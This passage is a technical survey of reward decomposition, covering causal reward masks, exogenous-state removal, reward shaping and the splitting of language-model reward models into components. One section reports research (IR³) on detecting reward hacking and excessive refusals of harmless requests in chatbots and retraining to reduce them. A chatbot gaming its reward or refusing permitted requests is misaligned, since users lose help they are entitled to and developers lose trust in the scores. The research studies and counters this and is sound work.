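Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that the masks, the reward function and the hidden rewards are identifiable. They assume that the agent observes the complete state, that no hidden variable influences several observed ones, that noise is additive and independent, and that the rules do not change over time. They also assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it.

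The proof writes the reward as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, g(s, a) = Wᵀφ(s, a). Leaving out discounting, the return is then

R = Wᵀ·[φ(s_1, a_1) + … + φ(s_T, a_T)] + noise,

an ordinary linear regression of returns on summed features. Adding a penalty λ‖W‖² gives a formula for W, from which Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data identify W.

The penalty produces a unique answer even when the data do not, so uniqueness doesn't show that the answer is correct. Suppose every episode in a building starts and ends outside room B, and entering B gives a reward of 2. The agent leaves B exactly as often as it enters, so an episode with n visits returns 2n. A reward of 2 for entering fits perfectly, but so does a reward of 2 for leaving, or 50 for entering and −48 for leaving. The penalised regression picks about 1 for each, although the true rewards are 2 for entering and 0 for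 leaving. Arjona-Medina and colleagues described a related difficulty for RUDDER, which they call the explaining-away problem, in which a network that predicts the return from later states can miss the earlier actions that caused the reward.

The faithfulness assumption rules out this example. Once the number of exits is known, the number of entries gives no further information about the return, even though entering causes the return. So the theorem may hold, but only because it assumes such coincidences do not occur, but deterministic rules in games and simulators create many of them. The proof also assumes the basis functions are known, whereas GRD trains a neural network.

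### GRD on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight simulated robots that received one reward at the end of each episode of up to 1,000 steps. Averaged over five runs, GRD learned faster and scored higher than three earlier redistribution methods on all eight. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it scored about 15,000 and the best alternative about 12,500. On Ant, a four-legged robot, GRD scored about 6,500 and the best alternative about 6,000. A version of GRD whose policy saw the full state did worse on every robot, so part of the gain comes from discarding some of the policy's inputs.

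Ant also tests the masks, because 84 of its 111 state dimensions are unused. GRD learned to disconnect nearly all of these from the reward. It correctly kept the links from all eight action dimensions, since the true reward includes a penalty for each. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the unused dimensions after training, GRD's score did not change, while the other methods' scores fell.

The masks also depend on the weight of the penalty on links from the state to the reward. These are the results on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, after a million steps:

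| Penalty weight | Share of state dimensions linked to the reward | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 159 ± 25 |
| 0.000003 | 50% | 220 ± 102 |
| 0.000005 | 66% | 262 ± 94 |
| 0.00005 | 17% | 158 ± 90 |

The true reward is the same in every row, so at most one of these shares can be right. An intermediate penalty gives the best average return, but the spread is wide. Reading the mask as an explanation of the reward would require knowing which penalty to trust, and the theorem gives no way to choose one.

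### Newer masks

*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns masks of this kind when the agent sees a reward at each step. Under similar assumptions, a state dimension is linked to the reward if and only if it still helps predict the reward once the action and all the other dimensions are known. All six coordinates of Monster-Treasure pass this test, so finding components also requires a test on pairs, such as the additivity test D, which shows that the monster and the treasure need not share a component. *Latent Reward* (2024) similarly criticizes Zhang and colleagues' approach for only extracting the state elements related to the reward, and uses language models to obtain a reward with several dimensions. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies redistribution to language models that reason in text, and divides the reward for an answer among segments of the reasoning,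 again by time rather than by source.

*Masked IRL* (2025) avoids zeroing inputs altogether, because one mistaken zero would permanently hide useful information. This method infers a single reward function from demonstrations and instructions. It adds random noise to each state dimension that the mask marks as irrelevant, and penalizes any change in the predicted reward:

L_mask = Σ_j (1 − m_j)·|r(s with noise in dimension j) − r(s)|

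This loss measures whether the reward responds to an input, so a network cannot lower it just by shrinking the input and scaling it back up, as it can with RD2's soft masks. But the mask must be supplied separately, while RD2 learns its masks together with the components.

*SLAC* (2025) applies masks to actions. Its robot learns a set of action dimensions, each trained to control one thing, such as the position of the base. A reward for reaching a place then depends on the base dimension, not the arm dimension, and SLAC can learn these dependencies from data. Designers supply the reward terms, so SLAC starts with the components that RD2 has to find.

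## Can the effects of actions show where to cut?

RD2's masks capture what the current reward depends on, but not how the state changes from one step to the next. Those changes also show which parts of the world the agent can influence. For example, a commuter can choose a road to work but can't control how many other cars there are. If the reward is minus the travel time, traffic may cause most of its variation. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) split the reward into a part that depends only on things the agent can't influence and a remainder, then train the agent on the remainder alone.

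The motivating case was a mobile phone network. An operator adjusts settings to limit the number of users with slow connections, but that number also depends on news, accidents, the weather and where customers are. If an agent tries a new setting just as a football match ends, its reward will fall regardless of the setting's effect. The agent needs many trials to average out these outside influences.

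### Exogenous state

Divide the state into two parts, x and e. The part x is exogenous if the transition probabilities factor as

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

The next x depends only on the current x, not on the action or the rest of the state, e, which is endogenous. But x can affect e. For example, traffic may slow the car down.

To be exogenous, x must be independent of all the agent's actions, not just the latest one. In a version of Monster-Treasure where the monster chases the agent, the monster's next square depends on where the agent is now, not on the move the agent is about to make. But the agent's position results from its earlier moves, so the agent can lead the monster around, and the monster is endogenous. It would be exogenous if it wandered at random.

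The reward then splits as

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a).

This assumption doesn't restrict the reward, because r_exo can be any function g(x) as long as r_end makes up the difference. The only difficulty is finding an x that is exogenous.

For the original Monster-Treasure, the split is uninformative. The wandering monster is exogenous, and so is the treasure if the agent can't move it, but both rewards also depend on the agent's position. If the agent is equally likely to be anywhere, knowing where the monster and the treasure are doesn't help predict the average reward, so the natural choice is r_exo = 0. Both rewards then stay in r_end, because the method only separates reward the agent can't affect from reward it can.

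### Why the agent can discard the exogenous reward

Let V(e, x; h) be the largest expected return with h steps to go. Dietterich and colleagues prove by induction on h that it is a sum V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h). With no steps left, both terms are zero. If the sum holds for h − 1 steps, then

V(e, x; h) = max over a of { r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a) + γ·E[V_exo(x′; h−1) + V_end(e′, x′; h−1)] },

where the rewards stand for their averages. The action changes neither r_exo(x) nor the distribution of x′, so both exogenous terms come out of the maximum:

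V_exo(x; h) = r_exo(x) + γ·E[V_exo(x′; h−1)]

V_end(e, x; h) = max over a of { r_end(e, x, a) + γ·E[V_end(e′, x′; h−1)] }

The top equation contains no decision, so any policy that is best for the endogenous reward is also best for the total reward. Suppose the endogenous Q-values of a bridge and a tunnel are −20 and −25. The totals are −50 and −55 on a day when traffic adds −30, and −25 and −30 on a day when it adds −5, so the bridge is better by 5 on both days.

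This also means that the freedom in g(x) doesn't change how actions compare within either component. Moving a function of exogenous state between two components shifts every action's Q-value by the same amount within each component. In Monster-Treasure, by contrast, moving a function of the agent's position could reverse an explanation, because the agent's actions affect its position.

The agent can ignore r_exo, but it still has to observe x. For example, if rain makes the bridge slippery, the best route depends on the rain.

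The proof assumes a fixed number of steps. If the agent can end an episode early, it can truncate the exogenous return, so V_exo depends on the policy. A delivery robot that loses 1 point per minute in a storm has a reason to finish quickly, and subtracting the storm penalty removes that reason.

### When removing it helps

The theorem guarantees the same best policy but no gain in speed. To see when there is one, Dietterich and colleagues consider a simpler job, estimating the value of one fixed policy by averaging the returns of N independent runs. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that the average is off by more than ε:

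P(error > ε) ≤ Var(return) / (N·ε²).

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to take N ≥ Var(return)/(δε²) runs. Write B_x for the exogenous return and B_e for the endogenous one. The variance of the full return is

Var(B_x + B_e) = Var(B_x) + Var(B_e) + 2·Cov(B_x, B_e),

which exceeds Var(B_e) exactly when

Var(B_x) > −2·Cov(B_x, B_e).

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, some invented variances give these run counts:

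| Var(B_x) | Var(B_e) | Covariance | Runs, full reward | Runs, endogenous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 800 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 128 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 32 | 80 |

In the last row, the exogenous return is low whenever the endogenous return is high, so the two nearly cancel. Their total varies less than either one, so removing the exogenous reward makes learning harder.

Given a model of the environment, the variance and covariance can be computed backwards from the last step, just as values can. No computation is needed if the exogenous reward averages zero in every state, because the reward is then pure noise, the covariance is zero, and removing the reward always helps. The condition applies to evaluating a fixed policy, but a Q-learning agent also has to explore and fit a network. Dietterich and colleagues argue only that similar gains are likely for such an agent.

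### Finding the exogenous directions

In many tasks, nobody knows which variables are exogenous, or the sensors mix them with the others. The algorithm starts from a database of steps (s, a, r, s′) collected by an exploring agent, where each state s is a vector of d numbers. It then searches for directions in this d-dimensional space that capture the exogenous part of the state. These directions are the columns of a matrix W, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and the exogenous part is x = Wᵀs. The rest of the state, s − WWᵀs, is the endogenous part.

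Ideally x would be as large as possible while x′ shared no information with e and a, once x is known. Conditional mutual information is hard to optimise, so Dietterich and colleagues replace it with a statistic they call the partial correlation coefficient. Let Y stand for e and a together:

V = Σ_x′x′^(−1/2) · (Σ_x′Y − Σ_x′x·Σ_xx^(−1)·Σ_xY) · Σ_YY^(−1/2).

Each Σ is a covariance matrix estimated from the database. The bracketed term is the covariance between x′ and Y that remains after a linear prediction from x, and the outer factors rescale it. The statistic is the sum of the squared entries of V, and a candidate passes if it is below 0.05.

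The rest is short:

1. Let the agent learn from the full reward for a while and store its steps.
2. Search for W.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts r from x, and call the prediction r_exo.
4. Continue training on the residual, r − r_exo.

The search has two versions. The *global* algorithm first assumes that all d dimensions are exogenous and finds the W with the lowest statistic. If that W fails the threshold, the algorithm tries again with one fewer dimension, repeating until a W passes. It stops at the first success because the largest exogenous space should contain all smaller ones. In the worst case, this takes d searches over whole matrices.

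The *stepwise* algorithm searches for one direction at a time, always perpendicular to those already tried. During the search, it checks only for dependence on the action, because e is not yet known. Before accepting a direction, it runs the full test with e included. A monster that chases the agent would pass the search but fail the full test. Each search covers only directions of length 1, which takes far less computation.

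The drawback is that the stepwise algorithm assumes exogenous variables can be put in an order where each depends only on itself and earlier ones. Dietterich and colleagues had no mathematical account of what goes wrong when this assumption fails. It fails for a clock, for example. Suppose the state gives the time of day as a sine and a cosine, and each step lasts an hour. The next sine depends on both current values, so when the algorithm tests the sine alone, the cosine counts as part of e. The statistic is sin²(15°), or about 0.067, which is over the threshold. The cosine fails for the same reason, and so does every mixture of the two. The stepwise algorithm would therefore miss the clock entirely, although the clock is clearly exogenous. The global algorithm can accept the sine and cosine together.

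### Errors in the test

Mistaking a variable the agent controls for an exogenous one is more dangerous than the reverse, because it deletes rewards that the agent could have earned. If x is truly exogenous, the best policy stays the same whatever function of x the algorithm subtracts, so a bad regression does no lasting harm. But if x contains something the agent controls, the subtraction can change the best policy.

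The formula above can let such variables through. It divides by the overall spread of x′, so a variable that the agent moves slowly over a wide range scores close to zero. For example, an agent that steps left or right at random in a corridor of 100 squares controls its position completely. The position has a standard deviation of about 29 squares, but each step changes it by only 1, so the statistic is roughly (1/29)², or 0.001, and the position counts as exogenous. If the reward rises steadily towards one end of the corridor, the regression removes all of it and the agent has nothing to learn from. Dividing by the spread of the one-step changes instead would give a correlation of 1.

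Correlations can also miss nonlinear effects. If a robot can push left (−1), rest (0) or push right (+1), and pushing either way heats its motor, the temperature depends on the action but may be uncorrelated with it.

The longer follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), corrects the statistic's earlier name, "partial correlation", and reports nonlinear problems where the linear methods fail.

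### The phone network and the road network

For the phone network, Dietterich and colleagues had five days of hourly data from 105 cells. The state was five measurements, such as the number of active users and channel quality. The action set the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and the reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. To train an agent, they built a simulator that joins pieces of the recorded history.

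Agents trained on the endogenous reward converged in 165 steps with either search algorithm. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement over the manufacturer's recommended settings. It eventually matched the other agents, as the theorem predicts, but took 90 more steps than they did, or 54% longer. The true exogenous variables of a phone network are unknown, so this test cannot show whether the algorithms found them.

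In a small road network the gain is easier to explain. The car earns 1/cost for each road it takes, so a road with cost 3 pays 0.33, plus the current traffic level X, which follows

X_(t+1) = 0.9·X_t + noise with variance 1.

The variance of X settles at 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.3, so typical swings of 2.3 hide the differences between roads. Both search algorithms learned much faster than the full-reward agent and matched an "oracle" agent that received the true endogenous reward. The traffic here adds the same amount whichever road the car takes. In a real city, a jam affects some roads but not others, and the part of its effect that depends on the road would have to stay in the endogenous reward. The car returns to the start after reaching its destination, so no trip ends the episode and the problem of early endings does not arise.

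### The anti-correlated case

Another experiment deliberately broke the variance condition. It has one exogenous variable X and one endogenous variable E:

X_(t+1) = 0.9·X_t + noise

E_(t+1) = 0.9·E_t + A_t + 0.1·X_t + noise

The reward is exp(−|X + 3|/5) + exp(−|E − 3|/5), so the agent should steer E to 3. A high X immediately lowers the exogenous reward and pushes E up slightly over the next steps, which usually raises the endogenous reward. The variance of the exogenous return was 0.235, below the 0.388 the condition requires.

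As predicted, the oracle agent learned more slowly than the agent with the full reward. But the agents that used the two search algorithms kept up with the full-reward agent. Dietterich and colleagues were surprised and concluded that the algorithms had discovered additional exogenous state.

That is hard to reconcile with their definition, because the system has two dimensions and the action moves E directly, so any direction other than X responds to the action. The regression is a simpler explanation. The oracle subtracts the true exogenous reward, which leaves a noisier signal. A least-squares fit subtracts whatever X predicts about the total reward, including X's effect on the endogenous reward, and its residual can never have more variance than the original reward on the data used to fit it. This applies to single rewards, not whole returns, so it isn't a proof, but it suggests that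 subtracting an estimate of r_exo can be safer than subtracting its true value. Using the estimate is legitimate because g(x) can be chosen freely without changing the best policy.

### Thirty dimensions

The largest test in the 2018 paper used a random matrix to mix 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, so the agent never saw any of them separately. For the first 1,000 steps, all agents learned from the full reward, and the endogenous reward they collected fell. After the split, both search algorithms did substantially better than the full-reward agent. The global version learned fastest and beat even the oracle.

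Dietterich and colleagues again suggest extra exogenous state. This is more plausible here because a single action drives all 15 endogenous variables and may barely move some combinations of them. However, the regression argument applies here too. None of the agents came near the best possible endogenous reward of 0.92 in the time allowed, so the experiment compares only their early progress.

Smaller tests checked the split itself. With two exogenous variables and one endogenous, the learned directions reproduced the exogenous values except in a few extreme states. With three exogenous variables that all influence one another, and a looser threshold of 0.1, the stepwise algorithm did as well as the global one, and both learned nearly as fast as the oracle. This gives some support to the ordering assumption, although the clock example shows that coupled variables are not always so easy to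 handle.

*Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* extends the tests to systems of 5 to 70 dimensions and replaces Q-learning with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

### One largest exogenous space

The 2023 paper also proves that there is a unique largest exogenous subspace. Two separate variables under the 2018 definition illustrate why. If x_1 and x_2 are each exogenous, the definition makes their next values independent of each other, given the current state and action. Their joint probability is then P(x_1′ | x_1)·P(x_2′ | x_2), which does not involve the action, so the pair is also exogenous. One can keep adding exogenous variables this way until none remain.

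Looking at each variable separately can miss an action's effect if the variables are not independent. Let x_1 be a fresh coin toss at every step, and let x_2 show the same side if the agent chooses 0 and the opposite side if it chooses 1. Each coin alone is fair whatever the agent does, but the agent's choice determines whether they match.

So the boundary between exogenous and endogenous state is identifiable, unlike most boundaries in reward decomposition. The coordinates inside each region can still be rotated freely. This doesn't affect the regression, since a linear fit on x gives the same prediction in any coordinates. But it means that if weather and traffic both affect the reward, the method returns one exogenous component that contains both.

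Other researchers use the same boundary to shrink the state. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), the endogenous and exogenous factors evolve separately and the exogenous ones do not influence the reward, so there is no exogenous reward to remove. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) builds the factorization into value iteration and Q-learning for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The controllable part of the world is often deterministic and the uncontrollable part random, and treating them differently helps. For instance, one observed change in traffic is evidence about what would have happened on every road, including those the agent did not take.

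### Splits learned from images

Linear projections are of little use on video frames. In 2021, *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* trained two models that jointly reconstruct each frame. One has to predict the reward, and an adversarial loss keeps the other from carrying any information about it. This separates the relevant parts of the scene from the irrelevant ones, but the relevant parts still include factors that affect the reward and that the agent cannot control. In 2022, *Denoised MDPs* extended the exogenous–endogenous split to images by learning separate hidden variables for what the agent controls, what affects the reward but is outside its control, and everything else. The reward is the sum of one term for each of the first two groups.

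A finer split also needs to divide the controllable part. The 2017 work on independently controllable factors gave each feature its own policy, which proved unstable to train. In October 2025, *From Pixels to Factors* instead used the observation that an action usually changes only a few variables, while the others carry on as they would have anyway. Its method compares the changes that follow different actions to find which variables each action affects. It recovered the true controllable variables from images of three small grid worlds, including one with a taxi that carries a passenger and one with a key and a locked door.

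### From factors to components

A reward component is a function of factors, so several steps remain after a method finds the factors. In Monster-Treasure, a method that learns only controllable factors would return the agent's row and column, which are not enough to compute the reward. Someone has to add the positions of the monster and the treasure, which affect the reward but which the agent cannot control.

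The next step is to group the factors into components. Applying the additivity test D to pairs of factors puts the monster and the treasure in separate components, each together with the agent's position. Whether factors can be controlled separately doesn't show how to group them. For example, an agent can pick up a key without going to the door, but if the reward requires both, the key and the door belong in a single component.

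After that, one can fit a function to each group, but the function f of the agent's position can still be moved between groups, and the dynamics don't determine where it belongs.

### Splitting a reward among several units

Sometimes the groups of variables are obvious from the start. A player in a strategy game may command a dozen workers, each with its own position and load, and a humanoid robot has two arms. *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions* (Marthi, 2007) studies agents like these, with several units that carry out tasks at the same time. The state variables of each unit are given, and the algorithm must learn how much of the joint reward to assign to each unit.

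His main point is that a good split often does not exist until the reward has been *shaped*, that is, rewritten to give earlier feedback. A standard way to do this uses a potential Φ, a number attached to each state, and replaces r with

r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run, the added terms cancel except for those at the beginning and the end, so shaping need not change which policies are best.

An invented example shows how this can create a split. Two robots each have a parcel to deliver, and the team receives 2 points at the moment when both parcels have arrived. The task continues until then, and γ is 1. If both robots are about to deliver, the reward is 2, but if only one is, it is 0. The additivity test gives D = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so no sum of one term per robot can produce this reward. Now let Φ be 1 while exactly one parcel has arrived, and 0 otherwise:

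| What happens | Original reward | Change in Φ | Shaped reward | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivers, B has not yet | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B delivers after A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both deliver at once | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The shaped reward is 1 per parcel, and each robot's share depends only on its own parcel. With γ slightly below 1, the same potential leaves small joint terms while one parcel is waiting, so the split is approximate.

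Choosing Φ by hand would require knowing the answer in advance. Marthi instead learns a shaped reward from simplifications that a designer supplies, which group similar states and treat sequences of steps as single actions. He then gives an algorithm that jointly fits the shaping and the split, and reports significantly faster learning in experiments with shaping alone and with shaping plus the split. The resulting components add up to the shaped reward, which can differ at any given step from the reward the agent receives. For example, Robot A's point for delivering first is useful for training even though the team has scored nothing at that moment.

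## How are language models used to find or name components?

In the examples so far, a game or simulator supplies the reward. A chatbot has no score to collect, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to produce one. People, or sometimes other language models, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. Training fits the scores to these judgments with the Bradley–Terry model:

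P(y_1 is preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the first should win about 73% of comparisons. The chatbot then learns to write answers with high scores. A polite answer with a mistake and a curt answer without one may get the same score, and it is impossible to tell why from the score alone.

Some reward models learn from separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Such ratings are expensive, so other methods try to split the score using only comparisons. They rely on the last layer of the reward model, which is linear:

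r = w·h + b.

Here the embedding h is a list of several thousand numbers that represents the prompt and answer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. Their product w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If h is a sum of parts, then r is the sum of the parts' scores. Every way of dividing h into such parts therefore gives an additive decomposition of r, and the difficulty is again choosing one.

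### Principal components of answer pairs

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, divide the embedding with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, has four steps:

1. Run both answers of each pair through a fixed model and subtract their embeddings: z = h(chosen) − h(rejected).
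2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, the average of z·zᵀ over all pairs.
3. Take the eigenvectors w_1, w_2, … of Σ, starting with the direction of largest variance. Each defines a component r_i = w_i·h.
4. For a new user or purpose, weight each component by how well it predicts a few example comparisons.

The data were 550,000 pairs, some judged by people and some by GPT models. An embedding of 2,048 numbers gives 2,048 components, and any linear score is a weighted sum of those components.

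The judgments have little influence on these directions because swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves z·zᵀ unchanged. The judgments can affect the directions only if the analysis first subtracts the average of z. The components therefore describe how answers differ, which may not be why people prefer one to another.

Luo and colleagues motivate PCA by approximating the Bradley–Terry objective for small score differences. They assume that z averages zero and add a penalty λ on large weights. The best w then satisfies c·Σw = 2λw, which makes it an eigenvector of Σ. They leave c unspecified, but expanding σ gives c = −1/4, and with a negative c the only solution is w = 0. This is expected, because no linear score favours the chosen answers on average when z averages zero. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

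Perpendicular directions also don't have to correspond to separate reasons. Suppose answers differ in accuracy and detail, both differences have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The principal components are then (accuracy + detail)/√2, with a variance of 1.5, and (accuracy − detail)/√2, with a variance of 0.5. PCA uses variance to resolve the rotation ambiguity, and here both of the resulting components mix accuracy and detail.

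Luo and colleagues tested their first 100 components on sets of comparisons about particular qualities to see what the components capture. With a reward model based on the small language model Gemma-2B, component 9 picked the funnier answer in 96% of cases, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. Each set had more than 80 comparisons, so the best of 100 components choosing at random would reach only about 64%, which rules out luck. "Humour" would still be a doubtful name for component 9, since it also tied for best on user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not inspect the components by hand.

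They also let the method choose its weights from five examples of each quality. These are the average accuracies over five qualities:

| Scores used | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained score, no examples | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| 100 random directions, uniform | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| 100 random directions, Gaussian | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| 100 principal components | 0.900 | 0.931 |

Principal components did best, but on Gemma-2B one set of random directions gave 72% of the improvement. Much of the benefit comes from having many scores and a few examples for choosing among them.

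### A sum of sparse features

Principal components are rarely zero, so every score is a sum of thousands of terms. A sparse autoencoder makes most terms zero. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_1 to d_M, usually many more than the embedding has numbers, and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them:

h ≈ f_1·d_1 + … + f_M·d_M + constant.

The number f_i is the strength of feature i in this answer. Substituting into the linear last layer gives

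r ≈ f_1·(w·d_1) + … + f_M·(w·d_M) + constant.

In *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, Nadaf (2026) calculates how much a feature adds to the score by multiplying the feature's strength by w·d_i. For example, a feature with strength 3 and a w·d_i of 0.4 adds 1.2. Nadaf had not yet applied this formula to a trained model.

Sparsity favours some directions over rotated versions of them, but it does not determine what those directions mean. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore reserves one coordinate for each attribute on a preset list, such as length or confidence, and trains that coordinate with examples of the attribute. This makes the coordinates easier to interpret, but the method can no longer discover which attributes matter.

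Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model, so that the sum is exact. Their model, SARM, starts from a Llama-3 language model. They first train a sparse autoencoder on activations from its middle layer, using about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then discard the layers above, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and train the lower layers and one weight per feature on 80,000 preference pairs:

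r = w_1·z_1 + … + w_M·z_M,

where the z_i are the feature strengths. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active in any answer. That is far fewer than 65,536, but still a long list of reasons for one score.

SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork, a larger conventional model. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered its score to 68.4, so the pretrained features contribute to accuracy, though this does not show that each feature has one meaning. Training the lower layers changes the frozen encoder's input, so a feature may stop responding to the texts it responded to before. Zhang and colleagues avoid outdated names by naming the features once this training is finished.

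### Changing a feature to test it

To intervene on SARM, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one data set, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in another data set. Scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores stayed largely the same.

Part of this result is guaranteed, because changing w_i adds a multiple of z_i to the score and so cannot affect an answer in which the feature is inactive. The experiment does show that the feature is active mainly on the answers its name suggests, including in new data, but not how a chatbot would behave after training on the altered score.

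Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested that too. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a chatbot raises its score through cues such as length without giving better answers. Their method does not need the original reward model:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the chatbot before and after reward training.
2. Train a new reward network to pick out the later chatbot's answer from among four earlier ones.
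3. Split the new reward into sparse features.
4. Average each feature's contribution over 100 to 500 known examples of hacking. Flag it if the average is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual value.
5. Retrain the chatbot with the flagged features removed from the reward, or with a penalty on them.

In experiments where the original reward was known, the reconstructed one had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with it. For a chatbot that refused too many requests, the method flagged 19 features. GPT-4o summarised the texts that activated them as refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. Retraining had these effects:

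| Training | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, the best existing method tested | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features removed | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 8.2% | 91.2% |

This is the strongest evidence here that sparse components can matter for behaviour. The names predicted which behaviour would change, and refusals of harmful requests did not fall. But the test changed 19 features together, so it provides little evidence about any one of them. A comparison with 19 randomly chosen features would show how much the selection contributed. The method also needs examples of the problem before it can find the features responsible.

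*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) intervenes on the training data instead. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of answers and looks for features that predict which answer people choose, so no one has to list the qualities beforehand. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the predictable preference in each of six data sets.

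The same feature can have opposite effects in different data sets. Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while the people who judged two other data sets disfavour them. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, people tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues used the features to find and relabel harmful examples in this data set, which improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. *SAFER* (2025) similarly chooses which training pairs to corrupt or clean up by using features that GPT-4o has rated as relevant to safety.

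A large contribution to the score is not by itself evidence of a large effect on it. Nadaf compared contribution and effect in two reward models, using the 64 attention and feed-forward blocks of 32 layers in each. He calculated each block's direct contribution to the difference between two answers' scores. He then replaced the block's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measured the change in score. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

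In one comparison, the last feed-forward block contributed most (5.60), but replacing the first block's activity had the largest effect (30.31). Early blocks affect all later computation, and other parts of the model can compensate for changes to a late block. Nadaf used only one pair of answers per quality, and blocks are not sparse features, so the gap between contribution and effect may be different for features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same distinction for sparse features, where a stronger association with an output need not mean a larger effect when the feature changes.

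### Judgments from many people

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives each answer one score. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) notes that standard training merges judgments by majority vote or a similar rule, which discards the differences between people. Those differences are informative for the same reason as a second player who is immune to the monster in Monster-Treasure.

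Suppose Ann's score for an answer is accuracy + humour and Ben's is accuracy − humour. Averaging their scores gives only the accuracy component, because humour cancels out. Subtracting Ben's score from Ann's and halving the result gives the humour component.

Low-rank models apply this idea to many people. *LoRe* (2025) assumes that everyone shares K components and differs only in the weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1·R_1(x, y) + … + w_uK·R_K(x, y),

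where u is the person. A table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each answer then has rank at most K, so it can be filled in from a small share of its entries. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) starts with a table of people and answer pairs. A singular value decomposition splits the table into initial weights for each person and initial component values for each pair. The method trains a network to predict those values from the text, then improves the network and the weights together.

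Ann and Ben's scores give accuracy and humour only because the example states their weights. If the weights are unknown, the components can be mixed, as in Sun and Shi's model. LoRe also requires weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. With two components, this rules out accuracy and humour, because Ben would need a negative weight on humour. It does allow the components accuracy + humour for Ann and accuracy − humour for Ben.

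In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights and divide each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They study the combined direction that everyone shares and each person's resulting direction, since neither depends on how the components are mixed. They do not interpret single components because the data do not determine them.

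They applied this method to PRISM, with 1,029 people, and to 200 people from a larger data set, Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the method correctly predicted about 67% of new comparisons, versus 64% for the original reward model. The shared part produced the whole gain, since setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by only −0.0007 ± 0.0019. For people not in the training data, fitting personal weights to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

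Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could find personal differences by creating 60 artificial people with different tastes. Each person's own direction predicted 91% of that person's choices, while the best single direction for everyone predicted 52%. When they added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong disagreements of this kind, but the real data may contain weaker ones, or ones that these embeddings do not represent linearly.

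Movva and colleagues did get better predictions on Community Alignment by giving each person separate weights on features that the researchers considered subjective. These features come from sparse autoencoders and have readable descriptions, which may make personal weights easier to learn from limited data. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show that finding personal components depends on the features a method starts with. This matters for later uses such as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which keeps LoRe's components fixed and learns only new weights when people join a simulated jury.

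An error in LoRe's published code produced misleading components. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. All the components converged on the direction that detected this punctuation, and the model predicted about 98% of new comparisons correctly. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The new comparisons contained the same error, so testing on them could not reveal it.

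### Names given afterwards

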